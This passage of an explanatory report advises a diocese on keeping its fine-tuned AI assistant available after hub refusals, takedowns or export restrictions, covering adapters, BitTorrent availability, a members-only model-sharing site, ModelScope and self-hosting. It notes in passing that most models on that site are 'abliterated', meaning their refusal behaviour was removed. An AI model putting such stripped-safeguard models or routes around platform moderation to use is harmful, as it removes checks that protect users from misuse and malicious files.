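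The government has already tried something similar with closed models. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The company couldn't check every user's nationality, so it shut the models off for everyone. The government lifted the restriction nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that the reversal showed how hard the restriction was to sustain while people could get similar capabilities elsewhere.

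If access to a hosted model legally counts as an export, officials could send the same kind of letter to a cloud company that hosts an open model. An American company serving the diocese's K3 derivative to parishes in Kenya might then have to stop, and might also cut off American parishes. The diocese could look for a host outside the United States. The letter would not affect a parish running the 27-billion-parameter model on its own computer.

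### Ways around a refusal

Sharing an adapter separately from the model is the cheapest way to get around a hub. The diocese could put the 319-megabyte file on its own website, and each parish would combine it with a copy of the original model. This keeps the values intact without the diocese having to host the full model. However, parishes need software that can load adapters, which will deter some of them. The diocese should also keep a copy of the original model in case the developer withdraws it. With K3, the adapter is still easy to send, but parishes would need to find a host willing to run it.

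Peer-to-peer sharing can preserve a complete model. In BitTorrent, the usual system, each person who downloads a file also sends pieces of it to others. There is no central copy to delete, but someone who has the file must be online. If each parish with a copy is online 10% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of finding at least one among $n$ parishes is

$$1 - 0.9^n$$

This is 41% with five parishes and 88% with 20. Pirate Face, an index of such files, advertises links that "can never be taken down", but a link is useless if nobody is sharing the model. Another index, llama.garden, lets users report torrents with no available copies.

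LibreAGI, a members-only BitTorrent site, tries to solve this problem by giving members four times the normal credit for sharing a model's last remaining copy. *LibreAGI* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, found 33 models there at the end of November, 23 of them abliterated. The largest was 84.5 GB, and the whole collection was 936 GB, about two-thirds the size of one 4-bit copy of K3. The site's public catalogue contains enough information for someone else to restart the sharing if the site closes.

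But LibreAGI accepts only files that match a public Hugging Face release under one of three licences. It can preserve a model that Hugging Face later removes, but not one that Hugging Face refused from the start. Hugging Face and a partner company scan uploads for malicious code, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. Parishes that use torrents lose that safety check. On its own website, the diocese should publish a checksum, a short code that lets people confirm they have the right file.

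Alibaba runs another hub, ModelScope, which could keep a model available if an American company or the American government objected to it. But ModelScope operates under Chinese law, so it would be a bad place to host something like R1 1776. A diocese could reasonably use both hubs, but they have different audiences, and many Western parishes have never heard of ModelScope.

Self-hosting protects the diocese from both hubs and inference providers. If it owns the server, it doesn't need a cloud firm either, though it still needs an internet connection. It can offer the assistant through a website without an app store's approval. But it won't reach people who would have found the model while browsing a hub or an app store, and it has to maintain the service. With a K3-size model, it would probably have to share the server with other organizations.

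Cryptocurrency would let a service charge people after card companies cut it off, but most parishioners have never used it and wouldn't learn how just to ask about Sunday Mass. The diocese would raise more money through an ordinary collection. Cryptocurrency also wouldn't help if a hosting company refused to run the model.
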